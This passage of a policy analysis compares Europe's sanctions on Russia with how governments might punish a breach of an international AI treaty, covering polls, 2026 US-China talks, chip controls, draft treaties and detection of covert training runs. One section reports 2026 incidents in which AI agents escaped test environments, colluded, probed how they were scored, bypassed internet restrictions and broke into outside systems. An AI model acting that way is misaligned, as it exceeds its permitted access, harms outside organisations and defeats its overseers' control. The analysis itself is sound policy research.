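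For a few weeks some officials hoped sanctions would force Russia to withdraw, perhaps through protests or pressure from rich businessmen, but according to Drezner they had lowered their expectations by the second week of March 2022. States almost never give up conquered territory because of economic pressure. Russia's attempt at coercion also failed, since European aid to Ukraine continued through the gas cuts. Each side imposed heavy losses on the other without winning a concession, as Drezner's earlier model predicts for adversaries.

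From the spring of 2022 the sanctions were meant to weaken Russia's ability to fight, and assessments differ on whether they did. Responsible Statecraft's *Why sanctions on Russia are literally backfiring* argues that they strengthened Moscow. Russia's trade with China doubled between 2021 and 2023, its exports to India rose tenfold, and Putin's approval rating went from about 65% to over 80%. The argument is weaker now, after two years of slowing growth, than when it appeared almost three years into the war. The approval ratings are also weak evidence. They rose straight after the invasion, so the war could have caused the increase without any sanctions, and people may not answer pollsters honestly in a country that arrests protesters.

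Russia's public finances give some support to the view that sanctions are wearing the country down. Hilgenstock and colleagues report that in June 2026 the finance ministry repeatedly cancelled or postponed bond auctions because it feared having to pay too much interest. They work at a Ukrainian institute that campaigns for tougher sanctions, but the Bank of Finland also thinks Russia is running out of easy ways to pay for the war. Denar reports that Russia's interior minister has asked parliament for money to relieve a staffing crisis in the police, where 212,000 posts were vacant in the spring.

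Russia's public debt is still below 20% of GDP, however, so the government can keep borrowing if domestic banks will lend. It plans to spend another 50 trillion roubles on the war over the next three years. In 2024, Drezner thought the war had caused more of Russia's economic hardship than the sanctions had. His view is supported by the estimate that Russia had lost $128 billion in export income to the war and sanctions by 2024, which is less than one year's spending on the war. Sanctions made the war more expensive, and Drezner's phrase "modestly useful" seems right for that third aim.

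### Why European resolve did not change the outcome

Russia invaded Ukraine and did not withdraw, even though European governments bore costs to sanction it. Putin may not have believed that Europe would act, or he may have wanted Ukraine so much that Europe's response made no difference. A reputation for resolve might have prevented the war in the first case, but probably not in the second.

Suppose Putin thought an invasion had an 80% chance of success and valued control of Ukraine at $1 trillion. The invasion was then worth $800 billion to him, leaving aside its military cost. Suppose also that severe sanctions would cost Russia $500 billion and he saw a 50% chance that the West would impose them. He would have expected to lose $250 billion from sanctions, so he would have invaded. He would still have invaded if he had been certain of the full $500 billion loss. If he had valued control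 of Ukraine at only $500 billion, the invasion would have been worth $400 billion to him. He would then have invaded if he saw a 50% chance of sanctions, but not if he was certain of them.

Much of the evidence supports the first case. Putin had long treated control of Ukraine as his main strategic goal. In the weeks before the invasion, his economic advisers told him that sanctions would do great damage, and CSIS concludes that he judged the war worthwhile even if they were right. He also expected to win within days, because his intelligence services told him that the Ukrainian state would collapse. A quick victory would have left the West with less reason to keep punishing Russia. He badly overestimated his chances of success, and no display of European resolve would have corrected that.

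### Did Russia have reason to doubt Europe in 2021?

Europe's mild response in 2014 was only one reason for Russia to expect weak sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions on the aluminium company Rusal in 2018 and withdrew them after they disrupted the world market, which must have suggested to the Kremlin that Western governments would not sanction important commodities. In January 2022 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the European Parliament that Europe needed its own dialogue with Russia, and Scholz wavered in public over whether an invasion would end Nord Stream 2.

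Russia's own decisions are better evidence of what it believed. Before the war, it moved reserves out of the United States but left a large share in Europe. If it had expected European governments to join a freeze, it would have moved that money too. After the invasion, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, admitted that nobody had predicted the scale of the sanctions.

The Kremlin did not expect the West to freeze its reserves, but it correctly expected the EU to keep buying Russian gas. In the summer of 2022, it wrongly expected its gas cuts to divide Europe.

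European governments could not easily have corrected the first mistake in advance. Drezner points out that they would have had to reveal their plans to convince Moscow that they were united. If they had threatened to freeze the reserves, Russia could have moved the money before it invaded. A threat to stop buying gas would not have had this problem, because Russia could not move its pipelines. But Germany, with no import terminal and low gas stores, could not have made that threat believable.

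## How threatening an AI violation looks to governments and publics

No binding international agreement limits frontier AI, the most capable models companies are building, so no government has had to decide whether to punish a breach. The available evidence is about attitudes and comes from opinion polls, official statements and draft treaties written by researchers. Most people who have taken a position on AI have paid nothing for it, whereas Europeans paid for their position on Russia through their energy bills and taxes.

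### What people fear about AI

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought development was too fast.

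The same people were about as keen for the government to protect workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, said he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. A secret training run in another country would not obviously frighten him more than a legal one at home. The pollsters asked about AI in general, much of which American companies develop, so the results are weak evidence of how threatening people would find another state's conduct.

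In the United States, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that competing with countries such as China was highly important, but less likely to worry about how fast AI is developing. The voters most willing to confront China may therefore be less willing to do so over a violation of an AI safety rule.

Outside the United States, the evidence is thinner and points to less alarm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces Ipsos surveys from 30 countries. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. Someone who likes a translation app but fears superintelligence could well have thought so too, and the surveys came before the incidents of 2026. Still, they give no sign that Europeans or Chinese people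 were becoming frightened enough to demand sanctions.

Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes toward AI had recently cooled after two years of improvement, most clearly among young adults. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one.

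### Polls that mention a cost

Americans choose strict AI rules when pollsters ask them only to choose between policies. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 66% of likely voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI, but 63% preferred a ban to no regulation. Some 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute favours regulation, and its headline results don't include the cost of any option.

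Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) comes closest to asking what voters would sacrifice. Voters consistently chose safety rules even if America might lose its lead in AI. That sacrifice is real but vague, because the pollsters did not say what falling behind would mean for respondents' wages or security. Respondents were also accepting limits on their own country's companies, which is different from paying to punish a foreign government.

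CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. Because both are possible only if China slows down too, these wishes could make an international agreement attractive and a one-sided pause very unpopular.

| Poll | Fieldwork | Who answered | Result | Cost put to respondents |
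|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | US adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast | None reported |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Slow AI, but do not stop it | None reported |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 78% prefer mandatory standards to no regulation | None reported |
| Annenberg | 17 February to 20 March 2026 | 1,330 US citizens | 65% say government has done too little to regulate AI | None reported |
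| Change Research | 5–18 February 2026 | 1,741 registered voters | Rules preferred to keeping the lead | Possible loss of America's lead in AI |

Support for international limits is harder to measure. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey study of attitudes to regulation, opens by asking people whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The question is unusual in mentioning a drawback of cooperation, but it covers global problems generally, so a person could answer 7 with climate change in mind and still oppose a treaty on AI.

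A better poll question would specify both the violation and the cost of responding to it. For example, pollsters could ask whether people would support banning Chinese electronics after a secret training run if the ban made phones and laptops 30% more expensive. None of these polls reports results for a question like that. This gap matters because European enthusiasm for sanctions in 2022 shrank once pollsters mentioned prices.

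### What governments said and did in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and their officials now talk regularly about AI risks. The White House said that the dialogue they agreed on in September would be held by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

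Neither government gave up much to set up the channel, but using it could require a greater sacrifice, because a government that reports an accident in one of its laboratories reveals a weakness to its main rival. The first honest warning would therefore be better evidence of concern than the agreement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that, under their understanding on military decisions, AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports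 an agreement on AI safety management. This is probably too generous, since The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found only general pledges of cooperation and no major breakthrough.

On the same day, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His main worry seems to be that China will overtake the United States. An American president who thinks this way might punish a Chinese violation of an AI agreement severely, but would be unlikely to sign such an agreement.

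The UN Security Council also took up the subject on 23 September, when it heard from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The meeting shows that governments considered AI a matter of international security, but it did not commit any of them to anything.

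Six days later Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The companies will spend some money if they carry out the audits, but the government gave up nothing.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Using these powers might hurt Europe, since a large fine on an American company could bring retaliation from Washington. But they give the Commission no authority over a foreign government that trains a model in secret. The EU has also been easing the burden on its own industry. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed duties for high-risk AI systems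 until December 2027 and August 2028.

### The American chip controls

One American measure did impose a cost on the United States. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. American chipmakers may lose sales as a result. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and Beijing could again restrict exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need.

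The government reduced that cost by exempting companies headquartered in the United States. Trump also put off tougher limits before he travelled to Shenzhen, telling reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." He suggested that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. Bessent, by contrast, said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips.

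The controls are evidence that Washington will accept commercial losses and risk retaliation over AI. But their purpose is to keep China behind, and China has broken no agreement by buying computing power. Washington accepts these losses and risks to reduce the threat of a stronger China, which may be quite different from the threat of a machine that nobody can control. This motive would not lead the United States to enforce an agreement that it had itself violated.

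*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a reason to think attitudes could change. In its model, a state benefits from joining a moratorium if losing control of AI would be harmful enough. The paper argues that governments increasingly perceive this danger, and points to expert warnings in 2023, opinion polls and the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in 2024. But setting up an institute to study AI is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a lead in it. The model also addresses why a state would stop its own development, and a state could benefit from a moratorium yet prefer that others bear the burden of punishing whoever broke it.

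### When AI agents broke into outside systems

The incidents of 2026 came closest to demonstrating the danger publicly. In July, OpenAI's AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each one, got out of a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them.

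Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Pointer writes that agents from major technology companies have also broken into the websites of research institutions and several government agencies.

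Trump continued to dismiss calls for more regulation after these break-ins. Members of Congress from both parties proposed new rules, but Pointer judged in October that none was likely to advance soon. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an investigation of the large AI companies, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation started before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The clearest official change is probably the incident channel with China, which would be useful for this kind of accident. It came two months after the attack, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the attack led to it.

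Public concern about AI does not seem to have jumped either. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by an American consumer group that campaigns for regulation, cites a March Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needed to slow down, close to the 64% in September who thought it was going too fast. It also lists a 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred slowing down. The questions differ, so small changes mean little, but most Americans were already worried before the break-ins.

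The incidents may be a poor guide to how people would react to a treaty violation. American companies caused them by accident during tests, and American officials could deal with those companies directly. If a Chinese military laboratory had released the same agents, many Americans would probably have seen it as an attack.

### Companies that stopped their own work

The companies reacted more strongly than governments did. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Pointer reports that OpenAI also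 cancelled the October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Pausing was expensive for companies whose income depends on releasing better models than their rivals, so it is stronger evidence of concern than a speech. It also shows that people who know the systems well can become alarmed enough to give up revenue, at least for a few weeks.

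A company that pauses work on an AI system is dealing with a danger from its own product, for which customers, courts and regulators could hold it responsible. It controls the work, can see whether the pause is helping and can resume when it likes. A government that punishes another state has none of these advantages. It is paying to change that state's decision, and may go on paying for years without success.

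### Who would pay under a draft treaty

Researchers who have drafted AI agreements do not claim that governments are ready to sign them. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes building toward an agreement in stages, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Later the two governments would open secure channels between officials and warn each other before major training runs. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles those secure channels, but neither government has promised to announce its training runs.

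MIRI suggests that an alarming crisis or near miss could create the political will that is missing now. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably a small example of such an event, but it did not change the president's position.

Under the procedure Scher and colleagues set out, a state that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge this and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the matter can go to an Executive Council, which initially consists only of the United States and China. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres.

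The council makes such decisions by consensus, so China or the United States could block a finding against itself. Surprise inspections also require consensus, so either country could block one at its own facilities. The formal procedure would work best against smaller countries, which are less likely to be able to train the most dangerous models.

A state could still act alone. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence may take Protective Actions, but outside emergencies it should first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Each state would decide for itself how much trade to sacrifice. Members must either assist reasonable measures against countries outside the agreement or not impede them, so a government could comply by doing nothing while its neighbours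 gave up trade.

The draft also only partly addresses counter-sanctions. Members promise not to answer a justified Protective Action with "reprisals or sanctions". But Article XII treats trade restrictions as steps that come before Protective Actions, so on a strict reading the promise doesn't cover retaliation against them. If Japan stopped selling chipmaking materials to a violator and the violator responded by cutting off Japan's supply of rare earths, Japan could not clearly appeal to the promise, although it could have done so after disabling a data centre. Better wording would fix the text, but a state that had already broken the main rule might ignore this one too.

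The enforcement articles provide no way to share the losses that sanctions would cause. The members of the Executive Council pay for the agreement's regular budget, which supports the body that tracks chips and inspects facilities. An exporter that lost its largest customer, or a country that lost its supply of batteries, would have no claim on that money. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. But those losses come mainly from obeying the agreement, and punishing a violator would add to them.

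Scher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of economic pressure, noting that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. Their draft relies on the possibility of force partly for this reason. A member may leave after 12 months' notice if it gives up or disables its large chip clusters, but it would remain subject to Protective Actions.

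Other proposals try to make punishment less harmful to those who impose it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that authorities could revoke a violator's licence to use AI chips, or that the chips could switch themselves off once a training run exceeded its limit. Trade restrictions would be another option. The paper models its approach on the nuclear treaty, under which states respond together. If the chips worked as intended, a violator would lose its computing power and other countries would lose little beyond future sales.

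MIRI similarly argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter violators even if some countries stayed outside. The coalition would have less leverage over a violator that had stockpiled chips or learned to make its own, and a large country preparing to break the agreement would have good reason to do both. The coalition would then have to restrict ordinary trade, and its own losses would be much greater.

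## Whether states would pay similar costs over an AI violation

European governments could see Russia's invasion on television, knew who its victim was, and had months to prepare for a winter without Russian gas. A government that learned of a secret training run would have worse evidence and probably less time to prepare. The violator could also be China, whose economy is ten times the size of Russia's and far more integrated with the rest of the world, according to Magnier, a South China Morning Post reporter.

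### Would governments agree that a violation had happened?

On 24 February 2022 nobody could seriously dispute that Russian tanks had entered Ukraine, but AI training happens inside buildings that can look like any other. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates what outsiders could detect, measuring each data centre by the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would do the same work. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a row of cooling towers, which looks odd beside such a small building. A program for recognising data centres from satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

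An H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. At that rate, a thousand chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 29 days, and satellites would probably not detect them. A run a hundred times larger would need 100,000 chips for the same month, and that many are difficult to hide. The largest violations are therefore the easiest to detect, but this may not last. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years of that trend, a model that once took 100,000 chips a month to train would take about 1,200.

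Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that looks for the regular rhythm of training in a site's electricity use. The test detected most runs within a day, even when the operator tried to disguise them. The best disguise still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but training an equally good model that way took 93% more computing power. Inspectors would need the power readings, though, and a state hiding a training run could refuse to provide them.

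Even good evidence leaves room for an innocent explanation. In January 2026 a Chinese military drone flew over Pratas, a disputed reef that Taiwan controls, and China called it a normal training flight. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reports that EU officials had rehearsed this kind of incursion three years earlier but had no response when it happened. The flight lasted a few minutes and hurt nobody, so doing nothing may have been reasonable. But the first breach of an AI agreement would probably look similar from outside, with a plausible excuse and no visible damage.

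### A danger without a victim

Europe often toughened its sanctions after Russia or its allies killed people whose names and faces appeared in the news, as with the downing of flight MH17 and the killings in Bucha. An AI training run kills nobody while it is under way, so no such event would push hesitant governments to act. The lack of victims might matter less once sanctions were in place, since outrage seems to have done little to make Europeans tolerate high energy bills.

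Distance would also matter less. Russia frightened Lithuanians more than Spaniards, but an AI system that escaped human control could threaten Madrid as much as Vilnius. Since no government could rely on geography for protection, a coalition might be broader than the one against Russia. But it might also lack leaders. Poland and the Baltic states pushed the rest of the EU toward tougher sanctions because they felt exposed first, and an AI violation might not produce similar front-line states.

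The hardest difference for a coalition to overcome is that the harm from an AI violation would not yet have happened. Western governments threatened Russia with sanctions in late 2021 but waited for the invasion before imposing them. An AI agreement would require governments to accept economic costs earlier, since Scher and colleagues want training to stop before a dangerous model exists. Once one exists, governments would have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see about a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction, but experts disagree widely, and a minister could cite a respected expert to support either acting or waiting.

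States sometimes pay to avoid a danger they foresee, as Lithuania and Poland did when they built gas terminals years before the invasion. But both had lived under rule from Moscow, which made the danger easy to believe in. No country has a comparable memory of losing control of an AI system. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 come closest, but they hardly changed public opinion or American policy.

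### Why chips are harder to replace than gas

Germany got through its first winter without Russian gas by using a fifth less and buying more from elsewhere. Countries that lost access to advanced chips would have fewer alternatives. Taiwan makes an estimated 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating in phones and data centres (Bloomberg Economics, republished in Insurance Journal, 2026). *How to Catch a GPU* reports that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

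This concentration helps a coalition cut off a violator's chip supply, provided the countries that host these companies join. It is a weakness if the violator can interrupt the coalition's supply. Bloomberg Economics expects that the world's chip inventories would last only weeks if Taiwan's exports stopped. By contrast, Russia spread its 2022 gas cuts over a summer, and the EU gave its importers months of notice before its bans on coal and oil took effect.

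The Taiwan estimates may be too high, because they assume an elasticity of substitution of zero in industries that use chips, so that output falls in line with the supply of chips. Krebs made a similar assumption about German heavy industry in 2022, and his highest forecasts proved much too pessimistic. Moll and colleagues draw lessons from the gas crisis for a conflict over China and Taiwan, and warn against underestimating again how well market economies adapt.

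Their argument is convincing for goods that many countries make, but less convincing for the most advanced chips. BASF could import ammonia from its American plant, but no country has enough spare factories to replace Taiwan's most advanced production within a year. Bloomberg's analysts think smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80% without Taiwanese chips, while revenue from personal computers would fall by only 30–40%, because Intel supplies most of their processors. Electric cars mostly use older types of chip, which are easier to find elsewhere.

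### The temptation to copy the violator

Europeans were tempted to go on buying cheap gas, but they had nothing to gain by imitating Russia's invasion. A state that catches a rival breaking an AI agreement would also be tempted to break the agreement itself.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might see such large benefits in cheating that they would spend billions of dollars to hide it. Members that comply would see the same benefits, and many would have their own laboratories. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements built on chips that can prove how their owners use them. It expects states to respond to a violation partly by no longer verifying or complying themselves. This threat is meant to deter violations, because carrying it out would make everyone less safe.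 But a government choosing a punishment may prefer this one to an embargo, because resuming training would give it a better model without giving up any trade.

Fear of AI could overcome the temptation to race. A government that expects nobody to be able to control superintelligence gains nothing by building it first, while racing appeals to governments that think the winner would stay in charge. The governments most willing to pay for sanctions would therefore also be the least tempted to race. But a coalition would probably contain both kinds of government. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so cautious members would be under pressure to decide quickly whether the agreement was still worth keeping.

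### If China broke the agreement

Suppose the United States, China, the EU, Japan and South Korea have signed an agreement like the MIRI draft. Inspectors find that a Chinese state laboratory has trained a model with a hundred times the permitted computation. Beijing says the model was for weather forecasting and refuses a second inspection. The other members believe their inspectors and discuss how much trade to give up.

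States would probably start by restricting chip sales. According to VOA, the United States allows Nvidia to sell China some processors, such as the H200, under licence. Cancelling the licences would cost Nvidia some sales, and broader limits would affect more companies. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan crisis would risk hundreds of billions in G7 exports* cites an estimate that a moderate dispute would put more than $79 billion of American exports at risk, including cars and tourism.

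The next step could be financial sanctions. The Atlantic Council's *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, a study of what the G7 might do, calculates that sanctions on China's largest banks would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at immediate risk. That is nearly as much as the United Kingdom's GDP in 2022, but it measures the value of the flows at risk rather than lost output. If a German company can't sell a €100 machine to China and sells it to Brazil for €90 instead, €100 was at risk but the company loses €10.

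*What if?*, a second study by Baqaee, Hinz and colleagues (2024), estimates the losses if the G7 and its allies stopped all trade with China and its allies while neutral countries kept trading with both sides. Three of the researchers had worked on the forecast of what losing Russian energy would cost Germany. In this scenario, Germany would lose 5% of its national spending at first, about 4% over the first year and about 1.5% a year in the long run. For an economy of €3.4 trillion, 4% is €136 billion, or around €1,600 per person. A similar model had put the cost of losing all Russian energy at only 0.2–0.3%.

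The table sets this estimate beside Europe's burden after 2022 and Bloomberg's figures for a crisis over Taiwan.

| Case | Size of the burden | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2022 to 2024 | Consumer prices about 7.5% higher; no robust loss of GDP per head | War, supply cuts and sanctions together |
| Germany's gas bill at its peak | About 3% of national spending more than before | Extra money spent on gas |
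| Full break in trade with China | 4% of German national spending in the first year | Forecast, with peace in Asia |
| Year-long blockade of Taiwan | 3.2% of GDP in the US, 8.9% in China, 5.3% worldwide | Forecast, mostly from lost chips |
| War between the US and China over Taiwan | 10.9% of GDP in the EU, 6.6% in the US, 11% in China | Forecast, with lost chips, halted shipping and sanctions |

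A break with China would therefore cost Germany slightly more than the gas crisis did at its worst, and the cost would last a whole year. Baqaee and colleagues compare the short-run loss with those of the financial crisis and the pandemic. Moritz Schularick, who co-wrote the study, said in the Kiel Institute's *Cost of decoupling from China for German economy severe but not devastating* that trade with China was "practically irreplaceable in the short term" but that Germany could manage without it. *Calculating the Costs of Decoupling* (2023), from the Berlin research institute GPPi, welcomed the attempt to measure the cost but called the scenarios unrealistic and the conclusions problematic.

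The war figures would apply only if the dispute over the training run led to fighting. They are also uncertain, since Leonard reports later Bloomberg estimates in which the world loses a little more than 8% of GDP instead of 9.6%, and Germany alone loses about 14%. The blockade estimate better fits a different case, in which the violator makes the chips and the coalition refuses to buy them.

In one respect, an AI violation would test resolve more severely than a war over Taiwan, because nearly all the economic loss would come from the coalition's own embargo and China's response. A war would reduce trade with China even without sanctions. Rhodium Group, a research company that worked on the Atlantic Council study, notes that banks lend $6.5–8 trillion a year to finance goods in transit, which supports as much as a third of trade. Lenders would pull back if fighting broke out, so governments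 that added sanctions would be giving up trade they were already losing. After an illegal training run, ships and banks would be working normally. Germany refused to accept a self-imposed loss of this kind in 2022. The Atlantic Council considers sanctions on China's big banks politically difficult in any case short of invasion or war.

China could also retaliate more than Russia did. The South China Morning Post reports an assessment that Beijing could restrict exports of critical goods and the activity of foreign investors. Bloomberg's estimates for the United States leave out the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets, on which the country depends heavily. Rhodium Group's *Retaliation and Resilience* finds that China is becoming better able to withstand Western sanctions, though an exchange of measures would be expensive for both sides.

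The number of members would matter because, under Itskhoki and Ribakova's rule about size, a larger coalition loses a smaller share of its income. China's economy is roughly as large as the EU's, so a measure that cost China 5% of its income would cost the EU about 5% too if the EU acted alone. A coalition three times China's size would lose less than 2%. An article in The Wire China, by the same writers as the Atlantic Council study, argues that it would be hard for the G7 to repeat its response to Russia, even after an invasion of Taiwan. Other countries would also have to choose sides, and Rhodium Group has studied Brazil, South Korea and Indonesia as examples of governments under pressure from both the US and China.

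Martin's research on sanctions suggests that a leader can attract followers by accepting heavy costs first. The United States would be the obvious leader, but Bloomberg estimates that it would lose 6.6% of GDP in a war over Taiwan, compared with 10.9% for the EU, 14.7% for Japan and 23% for South Korea. Followers who expect to lose more than the leader have less reason to be impressed by its sacrifice. Leonard describes an exercise in which Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. The Europeans thought their economies would cope until the delegates representing Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on it for military support.

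If the United States were the violator, the coalition would need China and Europe to act together against the country that protects most of Europe militarily. Punishing a small state that had bought chips and trained a banned model would cost the coalition much less, so enforcement would be easiest against the countries least able to build the most dangerous systems.

### How much governments would have to fear

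The rule that sanctions must be worth their expected cost can also show how threatening an AI violation would have to look. The stake now has two parts. Let *q* be the chance that the violation ends in catastrophe if nobody stops it, and *L* the loss the country would then suffer, in years of national output. With *p* as the improvement in the chance of stopping it, the government pays *C* only if

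*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

The table gives the smallest *q* that would justify the sanctions if *C* is 4% of a year's output, roughly Germany's first-year loss from a break with China.

| Size of the catastrophe | Sanctions raise the chance of stopping it by 10 points | Sanctions raise it by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 years of output, a very deep recession | Never justified | Never justified |
| 1 year of output | 40% | Never justified |
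| 30 years of output, a crude stand-in for the end of the country | 1.3% | 13% |

Ordinary harms, such as a damaging cyberattack, could not justify the cost of sanctions at any probability. But for a government that believes the country's survival is at stake, even a 1–2% risk would justify the cost if sanctions had a reasonable chance of working. This is the best argument that a coalition could form despite the cost, and it doesn't require ministers to be certain about AI.

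It does require them to think that sanctions would work, which is harder to believe than it was with Russia. The EU's main oil ban took effect more than nine months after the invasion, when Russia was still fighting, but a training run can finish in a month, and sanctions can't undo the training. They could still discourage the next run or persuade China to hand the model over to inspectors, but *p* would probably be closer to 1 point than to 10. If the sanctions lasted five years, the German loss would come to about 10% of a year's output, and every threshold in the table would be two and a half times higher.

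Each government also has a reason to leave the sacrifice to others. Suppose twenty states together would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and each thinks its own participation adds half a point. Even with its survival at stake, each state would have to put the risk of catastrophe at 27% or more for the sacrifice to be worthwhile for its own benefit alone. Governments are more likely to join if staying out would cause others to leave.

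The alternative to sanctions might be military force, which could be worse than doing nothing. According to the assessment reported in the South China Morning Post, governments would consider very costly economic measures in a Taiwan crisis because war would cost far more. The same could be true of an AI violation, since the next step in the MIRI draft is to disable the data centre, by force if necessary. A government that felt it had to do something might choose an embargo as the safest option. But at present neither the American nor the Chinese government acts as though its country's survival were at stake, so a full trade break over a training run seems unlikely. Cancelled chip sales and narrow export bans are much more plausible.

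### What governments could prepare in advance

Europe did a lot of its preparation after the invasion, when gas was scarce and expensive. An AI coalition could reduce its losses more cheaply by preparing before anyone broke the agreement, and its threat of sanctions would be easier to believe if its members had already prepared for them.

**Stockpiles** gave Germany time in 2022. Bloomberg Economics thinks reserves of chips and materials could soften a shock over Taiwan, though they would suit some products better than others. AI chips lose much of their value as newer ones appear, so buying several years' supply would waste a lot of money. Magnets, gallium and the older chips in cars and medical devices stay useful longer. They also matter more in this hypothetical, because China makes about a third of the world's mature and older types of chip.

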